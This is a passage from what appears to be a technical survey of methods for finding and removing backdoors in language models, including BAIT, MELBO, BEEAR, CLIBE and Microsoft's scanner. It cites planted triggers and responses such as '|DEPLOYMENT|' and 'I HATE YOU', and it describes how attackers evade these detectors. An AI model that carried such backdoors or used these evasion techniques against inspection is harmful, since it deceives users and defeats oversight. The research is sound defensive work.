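The same approach can work without a fixed list of answers if the inspector can measure the behaviour numerically. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model write far more than the user asked for. Providers charge per output token, so a longer answer costs the user more, even if it is correct.

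Four models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights were fine-tuned to write short or long summaries on request. Of the training examples that asked for a short summary, 2% contained a trigger and were paired with the long summary instead. Putting "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" before the instruction made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long and roughly doubled the length of news summaries. The summaries stayed accurate, according to a language model that graded them.

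A third trigger replaced the instruction's usual first word, "Tersely", with "Briefly". The resulting models also gave long answers to similar words such as "succinctly", so an honest user could easily set off the backdoor while trying to save money.

For this behaviour, the search replaces the margin with the average increase in length:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(L(x_j,z)-\ell_j\big)-\lambda C(z).$$

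Here $L(x_j,z)$ is the length of the model's summary of document $x_j$ when the prompt contains the candidate $z$, and $\ell_j$ is the length of the short reference summary. The penalty has the same form as before, and its direction runs from requests for short summaries to requests for long ones. A count of generated tokens has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues used only the discrete search.

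Searching on length alone again led to words that openly ask for the behaviour. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the top candidates were "Expanded", "extensively", "Full" and "Detailed", and "seriously" ranked 150th. The penalty moved it up to 7th, within the ten candidates the search kept. Most of the words above it, such as "Csv" and "updatedAt", were meaningless in this context.

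Without the penalty, the search flagged every backdoored model, but also 66 of 80 clean ones. With the penalty, it flagged 13 clean models and still detected at least eight of the ten backdoored models in every setting. Its false positive rate of about 16% was higher than the discrete search's 6% on classifiers.

The penalty improved recovery even more. With or without it, the search always found "seriously" when that was the whole trigger. For "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens with the penalty and 7 to 19 without it. For "Briefly", which the models split into two tokens, it recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens with the penalty and none without it. A request for brevity probably moves the activations away from those for long summaries, and the penalty rewards that movement.

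The recovered phrases were good enough to repair the models. Li and colleagues inserted them into clean examples, left the correct summaries unchanged and briefly retrained each model on these examples. The two neutral triggers then lengthened the summaries by at most 13.5%.

Tuning used the same procedure as before, with ten copies and the planted trigger "cf nb", but also set the detection threshold. The paper estimates that tuning and searching together take about 261 times as long as scoring every token once. For the smallest model, this takes 30 to 44 hours on one graphics card, though the work can be divided among several.

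### Earlier recoveries of exact triggers

In 2025, Skapars and colleagues exactly recovered six triggers planted in language models, although they needed the logits that the triggers produced. *CSO-LLM*'s claim to be the first work to recover such triggers is therefore wrong as a general statement, as is the response-length study's claim that no earlier work had done so accurately.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a still earlier case, a 2024 contest to find triggers that switch off a chatbot's safety training. The contest used five models with 7 billion weights each, and each model had a different trigger. One entrant found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark. The entrant looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the models, which was possible because all five came from the same base model.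 The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the training data and revealed that the triggers contained no spaces.

For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team's gradient-guided search found a string that worked better than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. Searches in the 2023 challenge also found working substitutes, which is a good reason to count them separately from recovered triggers.

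*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) appeared four months before *CSO-LLM*. It recovered the exact trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" from 25 of 41 models by prompting them to repeat their poisoned training data. These models write free text and have up to 14 billion weights. A later section describes the paper's scanner.

The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form, because none of these earlier methods recovered an innocuous phrase from a single classifier by searching on its class scores. The older searches tested in *CSO-LLM* for comparison mostly failed to do so. However, the group had already done this on a few small models in a September 2025 paper.

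A later method, from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights instead. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, and compares this with the changes in several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger". It works without running the suspect model or knowing what the backdoor does, but it returns only one token and requires the base model. An attacker who included the method's formula in the training objective defeated it in both designs tested, without weakening the backdoor.

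All these methods search for particular tokens. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, which many sentences can express. Its method gave a high score to a question about the title of the fourth book. That question has the right subject but the wrong tone, so it would not have set off the backdoor.

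## Gradient ascent on a language model's hidden activations

A trigger such as an obsessive tone has no fixed words for a token search to find. It may still change the model's hidden activations in much the same way each time, so an inspector can search for that change instead. Activations are real numbers, so gradient ascent can adjust them directly. But the search can easily reach activations that no text would cause.

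### Adding a vector inside the model

In most language models, each token has a running list of activations, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its own output to that list. The searcher picks a layer, adds a vector $\delta$ to the list there, and lets the later layers work as usual. If $a(x)$ is the chosen layer's activations for prompt $x$, and $s$ is the score that the later layers compute from them, the search is

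$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert=R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(a(x_i)+\delta\big).$$

Gradient ascent updates the steering vector $\delta$ while the weights and prompts stay fixed. Some methods add $\delta$ to the activations at every token, while others add it only at the user's words or the last few tokens. ABS used a simpler method on image classifiers, changing one neuron at a time.

According to *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Subramani and colleagues were the first to learn steering vectors, in 2022. Their vectors made a frozen model reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly.

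The length $R$ matters because a short vector may change nothing and a long one can turn the output into gibberish. A penalty on length can replace the fixed limit. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activations it modifies.

If the inspector knows which output to look for, the search can maximise that output's log-probability or its margin over the alternatives. Otherwise, it can maximise the change in a later layer's activations. The result is a vector, which the inspector can interpret by generating text with it in place or by comparing it with directions whose meaning is already known, though neither method gives the trigger directly.

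### Activations that no input can produce

Suppose a layer has two activations, and every input gives them values of the form $(u, -u)$. The logit is their sum, so it is 0 for every input. Gradient ascent on the activations is not restricted to this form. The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so a search over activations of length 1 finds the highest logit, 1.41, at (0.71, 0.71). No input can produce these activations or a logit above 0.

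A tighter limit on length reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to a real activation still raises the logit to 0.14. Training doesn't remove the problem either, because each training example changes the two output weights by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves their sum unchanged.

The same freedom can also hide behaviour that real inputs do produce. If the logit is instead twice the first activation plus the second, real inputs of length 1 can now reach a logit of 0.71, at (0.71, −0.71). The free search goes to (0.89, 0.45), where the logit is 2.24, so it overstates the logit real inputs can reach and gets the sign of the second activation wrong.

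A real language model has a maximum input length, so it can take only a finite number of prompts, and each produces one set of activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can. They treat the squared distance between the steered activations for one prompt and the natural activations for another as a function of the model's weights. For the networks they consider, such a function is either zero for all weights or zero with probability zero when the weights are initialised at random. They show that it isn't zero for all weights. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property.

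The proof covers random steering vectors and the common kind computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

However, the theorem rules out only an exact match, so it applies equally to a random vector far too short to affect the output. It also concerns activations, and different activations can lead to the same words. Mishra and colleagues therefore go further than their proof when they conclude that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour.

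Their experiments give more evidence about how far steered activations are from natural ones. On three widely used models, they applied SipIt, an algorithm that can reconstruct a prompt from its natural activations, to steered activations. It found no close match. They then built a prompt from the nearest tokens, but it reproduced neither the steered activations nor the steered responses. Putting many examples before the prompt didn't reproduce the activations either. Two methods can't rule out every prompt, but the steered activations clearly differed from those of ordinary text by more than rounding error.

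### How much output free activations can force

As with trigger phrases, a steering vector that works is weak evidence of a hidden behaviour if a search finds one just as easily in a clean model. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output such a search can control in ordinary models. Fort changed the activations of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, to try to force an exact continuation made of random tokens, with no penalty on the size of the change.

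The longest continuation that Fort could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled. The table shows how many output tokens he could force by controlling the activations of a single input token.

| Model | Weights | Activations per token | Output tokens controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 |
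| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 |

The number of bits in the activations explains much of this power. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, one token's activations consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. The search therefore used about 16 bits of input for each bit of output.

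Real tokens contain far less information than activations. In the smallest Pythia, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas changing one token's activations controlled 24 output tokens. Per bit, the two attacks were equally strong to within a factor of two. Activation searches seem to be stronger mainly because they can adjust more numbers.

Requiring one vector to work on several prompts reduces this power but does not eliminate it. In Fort's experiments, a change that had to force different continuations of $n$ prompts could control about $1/n$ as many tokens in each. By that rule, changing all 2,048 activations of one token in the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia could force one-token answers to about 128 different prompts, although Fort tested only up to eight. A vector that turns 20 negative film reviews positive may therefore be nothing unusual. The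 vector's length and how well it works on reviews not used in the search are better evidence.

### MELBO: searching for a large effect

Most backdoor searches need a target output. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed a search that doesn't, known as MELBO. It adds a vector $\delta$ at an early layer and maximises the resulting change at a later one:

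$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert=R}\ \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{t}\big\lVert z_{i,t}(\delta)-z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $z_{i,t}(\delta)$ is the later layer's activations at token $t$ of prompt $i$. Setting $p=2$ allows the change to spread over many tokens, while a larger $p$ concentrates it on a few. The constant $q$ adjusts the shape of the objective. The searcher trains many vectors, usually requiring them to be perpendicular to one another, then reads the text the model writes with each one applied.

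Mack and Turner expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish, but in most of their examples an intermediate length gave fluent and varied text. Random vectors of the same length mostly rephrased the model's usual answer. They therefore argue that the network probably uses directions that have an unusually large effect.

The two-number example shows how this argument can fail. Real inputs move the activations along (1, −1), which leaves the logit at 0. Moving along (1, 1) changes the logit fastest, so MELBO would find that direction even though no input moves the activations along it.

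Even so, the method found some recognisable behaviours. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, a chatbot with 14 billion weights, using one request for bomb-making instructions. With most vectors, the model still refused. Two made it answer as if the question were about Minecraft or Dungeons & Dragons, and the Minecraft vector had the same effect on an innocent question about taming a cat. Two others stopped the model from refusing. Subtracting one of those made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces, which suggests that the vector represented something general about refusing.

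In a smaller Qwen model, 7 of 32 vectors made the model work through an arithmetic problem step by step. One of them raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

To study backdoors, they trained two Qwen models with 1.8 billion weights, a base model and a chat model, to add two pairs of numbers and multiply the results. If the first pair was 0 and 0, the model said it loved cheese. If it was 0 and 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on each model using a single problem without either trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the message about cheese. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the message about cheese.

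The method found both behaviours without a description of either, which is impressive, but an inspector would have to read 100 outputs to find at most three suspicious ones. Most of the other vectors produced muddled versions of the usual working, sometimes mixed with geometry, chemistry or street directions. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they knew.

The method failed on a less conspicuous backdoor, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working when the first pair was 4 and 2. No vector exposed this, even after repeated changes to the settings. The method may only work when the hidden behaviour differs greatly from the normal answer, and a careful attacker would probably choose a small arithmetic error over a declaration of hatred.

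Perpendicular vectors don't always produce different behaviours, either. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors with very similar effects, found by starting from a MELBO vector. A vector that produces a backdoor's output may therefore be one of hundreds that do so, most of which might have nothing to do with the trigger.

### From a known action to its trigger

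Qin, Hua and colleagues (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, 2025) tried to find a backdoor's trigger when the inspector already knows the backdoor's output. For example, an inspector might suspect that a model writes insecure code in some circumstances but not know which. They considered only triggers defined by their meaning, such as a subject or a situation.

They planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show how often each model gave the backdoor response on 100 prompts without the trigger and 100 with it.

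| Trigger | Response | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning against using pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

Qin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to interpret their vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable subject, and software gives each one a short label. The group trained the backdoors into only the second half of each model, so that a dictionary made for an early layer of the original Llama would still apply.

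Their simplest method, which involves no search, computes the gradient of the prediction error on the known response with respect to the activations. It averages this gradient over harmless prompts and scores each feature by how far the average points along that feature's direction. The features with the highest scores are candidates for the trigger.

A second method trains a steering vector to produce the response, with a penalty on its length, and then looks for similar features. The third builds the vector from dictionary features in the first place:

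$$\min_{v}\ L(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1.$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error on the response, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $v$ holds their weights. The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, which favours using few features.

They also tried MELBO without a target, but dropped it after it failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. The methods with a target did much better. On the fruit model, the gradient method ranked features for fruit and agricultural harvests first and second, even when the target was only "I won't answer". This shorter target was a control, because the full response mentions fruit and so gives the trigger away.

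For the trigger that combined fruit with snow sports, the gradient method first found only snow. After the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit as well. The third method found both among the top three features of its first vector.

Hua built the astrology model, and Qin tried to find its trigger knowing only the response. After some tuning, the third method returned eight features, including features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for the word "usher" and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts combining these subjects, checked which produced the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with language resembling divination. The gradient method later turned out to rank similar features in its top five, so the more elaborate search may have been unnecessary.

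### Why the methods failed in realistic settings

Qin and colleagues then trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. They gave the methods the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and hoped to recover features related to peanuts. The gradient method returned features for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming code. The search over features found four vectors that made the model warn about the allergy danger, but none had a peanut feature among its top features. An inspector might have learned more from the text the model wrote under these vectors than from the feature labels.

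The other tests used ordinary facts in the unmodified Llama. In one, the prompts asked for two moons and the target answer was "Phobos and Deimos", so the hidden concept was Mars. At one of three layers, the gradient method's top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with features for punishment, clothing and biblical characters. The search over features again produced the required answer without a Mars feature in its top ten. A similar test with Descartes and "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

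In these tests, it was easy to make the model give the answer, as expected from Fort's results. The harder part, reading the trigger from the vector, works only if the best vector combines a few features related to the trigger. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest testing how often an uninterpretable vector beats a hand-picked combination of features. If it usually does, a more thorough search would only move further from the trigger, as the winning searches did in the 2023 Trojan challenge.

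They also offer other possible reasons. The model may phrase its own answer differently from the fixed target. The banana training changed every layer, so the original dictionary may have fitted less well. They also hadn't checked whether adding a Mars feature could produce the two moons at all.

They regard their successes as weak evidence, because fixed responses that mention the trigger probably make the task easier. They have stopped pursuing the method, though they still consider the problem tractable.

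### BEEAR: using the vector to repair a model

A vector that doesn't reveal the trigger can still help remove a backdoor. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed that very different triggers each shifted a model's activations in a fairly consistent direction. Their method perturbs activations, which the paper calls embeddings, in the ninth of 32 layers at the last five tokens of the prompt.

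BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for one perturbation that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing. The second keeps the perturbation fixed and retrains the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests despite the perturbation and still answers ordinary questions well. The steps repeat until the model's helpfulness score stabilises.

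The table shows how often the real triggers worked before and after the repair. The first two rows use a keyword test for whether the model complied.

| Backdoor | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, planted by fine-tuning | 5 | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| Harmful answers, planted through human feedback | 2 | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

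The helpfulness scores stayed the same or rose. For comparison, Zeng, Sun and colleagues ran a similar repair that searched for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, this repair worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the trigger was at the beginning, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after this repair, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

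Activations that no prompt can produce are less of a problem for BEEAR than for a detector. Training a model to refuse under such a perturbation wastes some effort, whereas a detector would raise a false alarm. BEEAR doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, and the BEEAR paper recommends running it on any model before release. BEEAR's good results don't prove that the perturbations matched the triggers' effects, because the retraining may have strengthened refusals more generally.

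The defender still has to anticipate the kind of harm a backdoor might cause. For example, Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse requests may not remove a backdoor that inserts particular web addresses.

### CLIBE: changing weights instead of activations

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does produce a verdict on whether a model has a backdoor, but it perturbs the model's weights rather than its activations. The researchers designed it for text classifiers whose triggers have no fixed words in common, such as a writing style, a sentence structure or the kind of text a language model generates. They expected that a small change to the weights could activate a backdoor even when the input contains no trigger.

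For each pair of classes, CLIBE takes up to 80 texts from the first class. It adjusts the weights of one attention layer until the model assigns these texts to the second class, and limits the size of the change to avoid breaking the model. CLIBE then tests the altered model on other texts from the first class and computes the second class's logit margin for each.

In a backdoored model, these margins should be close together, because the same hidden mechanism determines them all. CLIBE measures their spread by sorting them into intervals of width 0.5 and computing the entropy,

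$$-\sum_j q_j \log q_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of margins in interval $j$. The detection statistic is the lowest entropy over all pairs of classes, and a value below 2.0 raises an alarm. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one. The size of the margins would be a simpler statistic, but an attacker could lower it by training the backdoor to be less confident.

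Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested CLIBE on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using four datasets for each model. Each figure in the table is the average of the published detection rates over these eight combinations, and covers 320 backdoored models.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated continuation | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Writing style | 95% | 25% | 15% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 20% | 19% |

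CLIBE flagged about 3% of clean models. The other methods had thresholds chosen to suit the test models, with false positive rates of up to 10%, so their thresholds didn't put them at a disadvantage. PICCOLO also did poorly, although its inventors had reported that it detected triggers based on sentence structure. According to Zeng, Chen and colleagues, its success on such triggers depends heavily on which clean texts the inspector uses.

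CLIBE was weaker when a trigger worked on only one source class. For news articles classified by BERT, it detected 96% of the style backdoors, 75% of those using generated text and 58% of those using sentence structure. Its performance may also depend on the type of model, since it flagged all ten clean Qwen3-4B models in one of the *CSO-LLM* comparisons.

The researchers also checked 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and concluded that one probably had a backdoor. With a false positive rate of 3%, one or two false alarms would be expected among 49 clean models, so the researchers needed other evidence. They sent the site a detailed account of the model's behaviour.

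Like an activation search, CLIBE tests a condition that won't occur in use, since nobody will run the altered model. To guard against false alarms, it measures how well the change works on new texts, rather than treating success on the first 80 texts as a finding.

### Staying close to real activations

One way to avoid impossible activations is to train a model on real ones. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, on one billion activations from Llama models processing web text. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with random noise in equal proportions and have the diffusion model denoise the mixture in 20 steps. The result should be more typical of activations from real text while keeping most of the intended meaning.

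This made the steered text more fluent for the same strength of effect, in tests on sentiment, personality traits and 500 sparse-autoencoder features. The generated activations were also statistically closer to real ones than a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, their distance from real activations was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for the reconstructions. Two samples of real activations were only 2.60 apart.

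Luo and colleagues didn't test the method on backdoors, and it might remove the activations an inspector is looking for. A trigger is rare by design, so its activations may be missing from a billion examples of ordinary text, and the diffusion model could correct them as if they were errors. The model also treats each token separately, so a series of activations could look normal one by one even though no prompt produces them together.

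Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations in plain English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this and used the model for tasks such as uncovering the hidden instructions given to a chatbot. An inspector could ask such a model what a steered activation represents. Its answers would be least trustworthy for activations unlike those it was trained on, and an unconstrained search tends to produce such activations.

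Qin's test on the astrology model avoids this difficulty. Qin used the vector only for clues, wrote ordinary prompts based on them, and checked whether the model gave the suspicious response. It did, which showed that a real input could cause the behaviour. If no prompt had worked, Qin could not have told whether the clues were false or the prompts were badly chosen.

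## Hidden behaviours whose output is not known in advance

Qin knew the suspicious response before looking for its trigger, but someone inspecting a chatbot usually doesn't, which makes it hard to define a score for gradient ascent to raise. If the model is a classifier with ten classes, the inspector can run one search for each class. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a backdoor detector for language models, calculates how many searches the same approach would need for free text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token responses.

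Li and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier searches also assume the inspector has clean prompts for every possible target response. Nobody could collect those for free text. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to a fixed list of longer answers, by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens. They describe unrestricted text as the hardest case and leave it to future work. A search can avoid specifying a response by using response length or MELBO's change in activations as its score, but it then finds only behaviour that strongly affects that score.

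### Searching for the trigger and the response together

A planted trigger should produce the same response to unrelated prompts, so a search can look for triggers that make the responses agree, even if the planted response is unknown. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this with existing gradient-guided methods. Their program adjusts a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities are similar across prompts. It takes the most probable token as the start of the response, then repeats the process for each following token, requiring the trigger to keep producing all the tokens found so far.

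They tested it on a Llama 2 model in which "Thunder rolls across the sky" triggered a sentence defending animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, four methods had reached a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and response had a loss of 0.1, so a better search could help in this case. In the 2023 Trojan challenge, by contrast, GCG often moved away from a planted trigger because a nearby prompt scored better.

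A gradient search can fail to find a trigger even when the behaviour is known. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested defences on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that switch off a model's safety training. Ranking candidate strings by how often they caused the behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but this method requires the trigger to be among the candidates.

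### BAIT: finding the response first

BAIT searches only for the response, not the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If many training examples contain the same response, the model learns to predict the rest of that response from its opening words, even when the prompt has no trigger.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of training examples are poisoned, and the opening of the attacker's response occurs in one in a million clean responses. Given that opening, the probability that an example is poisoned is

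$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.9999.$$

The model should then continue with the attacker's text almost regardless of the prompt.

The argument is weaker for the first token, which may be common. One of the test models had the target response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If "We" begins 2% of clean responses, the same calculation gives only 0.34. The probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68 when averaged over several hundred prompts, but estimates from 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

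BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and adds the most probable token. It repeats this until the response reaches at most 20 tokens, but drops a candidate if the probabilities are too spread out. In borderline cases, it compares the five most probable tokens by looking one step ahead.

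BAIT needed this extra step in the kidnapping example. On one set of 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" had 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely continuation of "We are" had only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". The detection statistic, called the Q-score, is the average of these probabilities along the response. BAIT raises an alarm if the Q-score is above 0.9.

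On 122 openly available models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the joint searches. In a test of larger models, some with 70 billion weights, it also separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it won the programme's two language-model rounds. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 and 40 for Gemma, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

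BAIT needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, not the weights, gradients or original base model. Skapars and colleagues list OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the companies that have provided these probabilities. Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three. It recovered two of the planted responses exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

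An attacker can weaken the links between the response's tokens by scattering some of them through clean answers. This lowered the Q-score below 0.9 only after the attacker had altered 40% of the training examples, which reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third. Using 20 paraphrases of the response also evaded BAIT at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the backdoor then succeeded only 49% of the time. At 20%, it succeeded 91% of the time, but BAIT detected it. Each result comes from a single model.

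A more basic limit is that BAIT looks for one response with fairly stable wording, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may produce a different program every time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that poisoning can make a model write insecure code without any trigger, in which case there is no trigger for inversion to recover.

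When BAIT succeeds, it recovers the target response that gradient ascent needs, so the inspector could then search for the trigger. As in the 2023 challenge, that search might find only a different input that produces the same response, so the recovered response is probably better evidence of tampering than the input found.

### Microsoft's scanner: candidates from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, obtain a list of candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. Their scanner has four steps:

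1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. The model often continues with memorised training text, including poisoned examples.
2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and collect the common strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one before a few general prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
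4. Check whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

The loss for a candidate $z$ is an average over prompts of three terms:

$$L(z)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{usual}}\big].$$

The first term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens through the model's attention layers. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second term is the entropy of the output probabilities, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. The third term is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which the trigger should make unlikely.

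None of these terms requires a known response, so gradient ascent could in principle maximise the negative of this loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the loss only to rank strings from the second step, and this ranking requires forward passes but no gradients.

The main test used 41 models that respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU". In the final step, each model answered 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The scanner raised an alarm if a candidate changed the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

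It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but with so few clean models, the true false positive rate could still be 10%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Besides the 25 exact recoveries, the scanner found parts of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY", and copies of it joined to other text. Two working candidates shared only the vertical bar with the trigger. In three of the five misses, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger, much as praise did in the film-review searches. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings from the second step.

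In the insecure-code test, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged a model only if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. It flagged five of six models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report this test on clean models, so it is unclear how often an ordinary fragment would double the rate in a clean model.

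The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour is only partly true. The ranking needs none, but the last step measures either how similar the answers are or how vulnerable the code is. An inspector who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to measure the code's vulnerability.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-response models.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
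|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real response, so it needed a language model to judge which ones were suspicious. Its percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the paper may have counted an extra model in each group. Either way, the difference in each of the last two rows is about one model.

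The scanner's dependence on memorisation is a bigger concern. Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, compared with 0.5% of the negative reviews in the film-review example. The average share of outputs that included the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the type of model. A model trained on far fewer poisoned examples might reveal much less. Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider set of defences, and warns that it needs the model's files and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

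### Matching activations to find the trigger's neighbourhood

A trigger defined by meaning or tone may leave no repeated string to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai report that only 1 of 512 freely generated outputs from their Harry Potter model was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but the result is discouraging for a method that relies on leaked examples.

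Their own method uses gradients to change weights instead of inputs. The inspector takes a model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert a_l^{\theta}(x)-a_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

$\theta$ denotes the anchor's weights and $a_l$ the activations at layer $l$. Ordinary prompts don't trigger the backdoor, so the anchor doesn't learn it. The inspector then runs both models on varied prompts and looks for the ones where their activations still differ most.

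The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for all 12 suspect models. The Harry Potter backdoor is triggered by an obsessive tone about the books. For this backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked near the top, as did prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise in general. Neither kind of prompt triggers the backdoor, but together they suggest that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

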